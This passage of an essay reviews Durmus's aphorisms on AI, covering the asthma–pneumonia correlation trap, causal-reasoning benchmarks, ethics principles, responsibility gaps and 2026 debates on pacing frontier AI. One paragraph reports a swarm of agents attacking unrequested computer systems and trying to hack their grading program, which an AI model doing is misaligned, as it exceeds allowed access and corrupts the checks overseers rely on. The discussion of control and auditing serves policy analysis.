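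As an invented example, suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care, 20% would die if they stayed at home, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. A program trained on the records estimates the risk of death given asthma under the usual care, P(death | asthma), at about 5%. The hospital needs to know the risk if it sends the patient home, P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is 20%. Here "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing it. The 5% estimate makes asthma patients look safer than the average pneumonia patient, although their risk at home would be nearly twice the average.

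Durmus's "why" is well chosen here. Someone who asked only whether asthma affects survival would find that it does in these records, because asthma got patients into intensive care. To see the danger, one has to ask how it affects survival and whether the effect would continue once the hospital changed its practice.

In this case, though, the question came from people rather than the system. The most accurate models in the 1990s study were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they feared there were similar errors they didn't know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe to send home because they had received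 especially intensive treatment.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a newer method to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their model adds up separate risk scores for factors such as age, temperature and asthma, and for some pairs of factors, and shows each score as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried on these records, and doctors could still read it. It again linked asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete or redraw the graphs that show such patterns.

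The researchers warn that their model is still based on correlation, though it is tempting to read its graphs as causal. Explainability helped because doctors could see the pattern and already knew about intensive care. A reader without that knowledge might have accepted the rule or invented a reason for it, which is the danger in Durmus's third aphorism.

Not every system needs to account for why a correlation holds, either. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care can use the correlation as it stands. The aphorism holds for systems that guide action, where acting on a prediction can change the conditions that made it true.

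### How well AI systems now reason about causes

Current AI systems can do much more of this reasoning themselves. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve AI models on three levels of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. The lowest level is about what tends to occur together, and the next is about what would happen if someone intervened. The highest is about what would have happened if circumstances had been different, such as whether a patient who survived in intensive care would have died at home. The models received a story about a system and usually a table of data, and could write programs to analyse them.

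Every model identified almost without error which things in the story affect which. The models differed more in recognising when the data could not answer a question. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be calculated when the causal structure didn't allow it. Some models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best at these decisions, passing 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the more realistic of two exams and 90% on the harder one.

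Models do less well when they have to decide what to investigate. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. Each model could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair and explaining the fault. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at both in 43% of cases, and the weakest models in none. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. But in a separate test, where the researchers stated the causal question in advance, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly.

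Correlation was also a useful starting point. A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested whether changing them made a difference. It repaired 51% of the systems without explaining why anything happened. GPT-6 Astra repaired 53%, counting repairs that it could not fully explain.

Hospitals often can't run such a check. To measure the true risk for asthma patients at home, doctors would have to withhold intensive care from some of them, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. Even if a system had identified the problem in the pneumonia records, resolving it would have required medical knowledge that the records didn't contain.

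## Aphorisms on ethics, responsibility and control

"You can't do AI-Ethics without Ethics," Durmus writes. Taken literally, this is obviously true, so its interest depends on what he thinks people are leaving out. He could mean moral theory, which tries to explain what makes an action right or an arrangement fair. Or he could mean good character, and be complaining about people who discuss AI ethics without behaving well themselves.

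### Theory, character and enforcement

There is a good case for theory, because most people agree that AI systems should be fair but disagree about what that means when someone has to build one. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans, and two groups of applicants repay at different rates. The bank can approve the same share of each group or require the same expected repayment from everyone, but it usually can't do both. To choose between them, it needs some view of what fairness is.

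Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably interpret them in conflicting ways. At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by then, and he suspects that their shared wording hides disagreement about what to do. In *AI Ethics*, a short book also meant for general readers, Mark Coeckelbergh makes the related argument that we need a theory of justice to say when a bias becomes unacceptable, according to Santoni de Sio's review.

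But theory can only partly guide a developer. Mittelstadt describes how a principle has to become a more specific norm and then a technical requirement. Each step needs its own justification, so people who agree on the principle may still reject the requirement. Even in medicine, doctors rarely reason from high-level principles; they rely more on precedents and hospital policies.

Good character is a weaker candidate for what is missing. A developer with strong convictions still works for a company whose main duty is to its shareholders, and may suffer serious consequences for putting the public first. Mittelstadt finds some hope in protests by Google employees, but he thinks it unacceptable that users should have to depend on developers' consciences. Written codes of conduct aren't enough by themselves either. He cites a meta-analysis in which simply having a code had no discernible effect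 on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

His comparison with medicine shows what else is missing. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and the law obliges them to serve it. They have centuries of professional norms and tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees. Medical boards can take away their licences. AI developers have little of this. A software engineer expelled from a professional body can keep working, because most countries don't require a licence for the job. Medicine acquired some of its rules only after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings.

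The aphorism is true whether Durmus meant theory or character, but someone could have plenty of both and still build a harmful system because nobody had the power to stop it. He gets closer to this problem in the 2022 edition, where the Leanpub sample includes his call for "clear and uniform ethical guidelines that must be put into practice". Mittelstadt would agree that guidelines must be put into practice. Making them both clear and uniform is harder, because guidelines that cover both a medical scanner and a film recommendation have to be too abstract for a developer to act on.

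Guidelines were also plentiful in 2022. *From What to How* (2019) compares five prominent sets of principles and finds an emerging consensus, which is fragile because differences in wording make it hard to know whether the principles mean the same thing. It also describes a large gap between principles and practice, so the practical application Durmus asks for at the end of his sentence was scarce.

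Companies could try to fill that gap by appointing someone responsible for ethics, and one article in the 2022 edition is titled "Do Companies need a Chief AI-Ethics Officer?" Mittelstadt's evidence suggests that much would depend on the officer's powers. He notes that putting an ethicist on a development team costs money and that companies may drop ethical considerations when they conflict with commercial ones. If the officer could only give advice, companies could ignore it, much as they can ignore a code that nobody enforces.

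### Who answers for harm done by a machine?

The blurb of the 2022 edition includes accountability among its values, but naming the value doesn't tell anyone who should answer when a machine causes harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, a former computer programmer, worked on this question nearly two decades earlier. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
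2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and the manufacturer answers for it if the machine does something else.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has information that people lack, or would cost too much to watch.
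5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

It follows that machines will cause some harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

One of his examples is an adaptive elevator in an office tower. It learns from the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error, as this one does, has to make errors, so the mistake was not a defect in the usual sense either.

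The third premise is probably the weak point. The manufacturer can predict that an elevator that experiments will sometimes strand somebody, even if it can't predict whom or when, and it could program a maximum waiting time. We blame drunk drivers even if they didn't foresee which pedestrian they would hit. Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but regards this as a separate question. He also says that statistics about how well elevators usually perform don't guarantee anything about a particular one. This is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk even when the outcome isn't guaranteed.

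His example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer is open to a similar reply. The programmer accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias thinks this was the right choice, and concludes that the programmer is not to blame when a healthy patient gets a frightening result. He may be right, but somebody made that choice and can explain it to the patient. Being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs is one of the two meanings of responsibility that Matthias gives at the start of his paper.

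Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence*, develop this kind of distinction into a general reply. They divide Matthias's gap into four:

- nobody deserves blame for the harm;
- nobody can explain it to the people affected;
- officials can't account to the public for the systems they use;
- the people who design and run a system don't recognise their duties in advance.

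Some of these gaps have organisational or legal causes, so they can also arise with machines that don't learn. The proposed remedy is "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and the people in charge can understand it and answer for it.

This helps most where a person can do that job. If nobody can follow what a machine is doing, a nominal supervisor is just someone to blame. The remaining option is not to use the machine there, which Matthias rules out in his fifth premise because he thinks most citizens wouldn't accept it. He is likely right about elevators and about cancer screening in areas without a pathologist, but that is much less obvious for weapons.

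Coeckelbergh discusses similar questions in one chapter, which Santoni de Sio summarises. Coeckelbergh takes two conditions for responsibility from Aristotle, control over an action and knowledge of what one is doing, and asks whether the driver of a partly automated car meets them. He then adds the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say how much of it is due to any one of them, and AI adds many machines to the people involved. Santoni de Sio would have liked an explicit discussion of Matthias's gap, the subject of a paper he had published eleven days before he submitted the review. Even without that discussion, readers can apply the two conditions to a case the book never mentions.

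Coeckelbergh can also sound like Durmus. In a line that Santoni de Sio quotes, he says that listing principles is one thing and applying them is another, and Durmus's aphorism on explainability has nearly the same construction. But Coeckelbergh's sentence belongs to two chapters on actual policy proposals, so a reader who doubts it can look at the cases.

### Judgement and power

Human control also depends on people having good judgement. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people learn moral judgement through practice and may lose it if they let machines make the decisions they would have practised on. If she is right, meaningful human control could weaken over time. A supervisor who approves a program's recommendations all day may be a poor judge by the time one of them is badly wrong. This is a better argument for attending to character than a simple appeal to developers to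 be good, because an employer could change how often people decide for themselves.

Responsibility also depends on who has the power to avoid it. Durmus complains about the dominance of a few "Big-Techs" and then says it could have adverse effects "on AI". The focus on harm to AI is odd. He may be thinking of weaker competition or narrower research, but his remark leaves out the people whose data and jobs are at stake.

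Rainer Mühlhoff's *The Ethics of AI* (2025) treats power as a main subject of the field. On this view, we should ask whether a particular output is fair and also who gains the ability to predict and steer other people's behaviour. Santoni de Sio traces the power of companies such as Google and Facebook to the personal data they collect on a massive scale, and doubts that much ethical AI is possible while so few hold that power. Matthias has moved in the same direction, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

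### No full interference until control is solved

Durmus makes his most definite claim in the 2022 edition's short entry on the control problem. He writes that we should let AI "interfere fully in our lives" only once we have found a satisfactory solution to the problem, "and not before". Unlike a call to be mindful, this is a condition we could in principle check.

In practice, we would first have to know what "fully" means. Durmus doesn't say where the line falls between a program that suggests films, which interferes a little, and one that runs a power grid and can't be overridden, which interferes a great deal. He sells AI, so he can't want to forbid it in ordinary business. "Satisfactory" is just as vague. No solution will remove all risk, and a method that controls today's systems may fail on stronger ones. He also doesn't say who "we" are. The company that built a system, its customers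 and a government regulator could easily reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

The best argument for such a condition is that some mistakes can't be undone. If a system resists correction, we lose the usual method of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The condition also puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy AI, much as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

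Durmus was also early in saying that the problem got too little attention, as he published the entry about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coeckelbergh, by contrast, treated worries about superintelligent machines as ethically irrelevant for the time being, and Santoni de Sio found that discussion "particularly good". In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at his own company. The agents were not superintelligent and the economic damage was minimal, but Durmus still gave readers a better idea of what was coming than Coeckelbergh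 did.

There are serious arguments against delay. If AI speeds up medicine, people will die waiting for treatments that could have come sooner, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Researchers may also need advanced systems to learn how to control them. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is stronger against a ban on building such systems than against Durmus, who only wants to limit how far they enter our lives and could let researchers study them in the meantime.

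The hardest objection to a pause is that others may not wait, and Amodei rejects one partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause anyway, to gain time and show China that it is serious about a deal. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

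### Pacing and auditing in late 2026

In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation on the most advanced models. He and Lifland give different answers to the questions that Durmus leaves open.

| | Amodei | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has to wait? | Using a much stronger model to improve the next ones | AI research and development in general |
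| Until when? | For 60 to 90 days at first, or longer if an agency decides | Until people know with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely, unless a deal with China fails |
| Who decides? | The government, through a defined administrative process | Governments, through an international agreement |

Lifland is closer to Durmus, because the pause would last until someone had solved a problem. Amodei's waiting period ends on a date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Elsewhere in the outline, he comes closer to a condition when he says that the government should be able to block training or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes, because the science of assessing such risks is immature.

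The delays may also be short. In a model Lifland reports, a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, postpones the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It postpones the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is already trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued. The company has also put off training its next model by six weeks, but its other research goes on, and in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but they give some idea of how far current measures are from "not before".

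Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei himself warns against relying on companies to regulate themselves. A single company that defects could put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. Stanton also quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects Democrats in the new Congress to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

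For now, the American measures are mostly voluntary. On 3 December, six companies that had signed an accord with the White House agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how they will set up controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

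These commitments assign work to named groups of people, unlike Durmus's "we". But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a more basic problem in September, when Amodei compared outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An auditor whom a company hires under a voluntary pledge has no such backing, and may find a fault but be unable to make anyone correct it.

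Courts could provide some of the missing pressure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that new regulation should not weaken existing liability law, and that AI companies should answer for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule alone, a company that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for harm it could not have predicted, and the victim would be left in Matthias's gap. A legislature could close the financial part of the gap by making companies pay regardless of fault or requiring them to insure against such harm, though neither measure would give the victim an explanation of why the harm happened.
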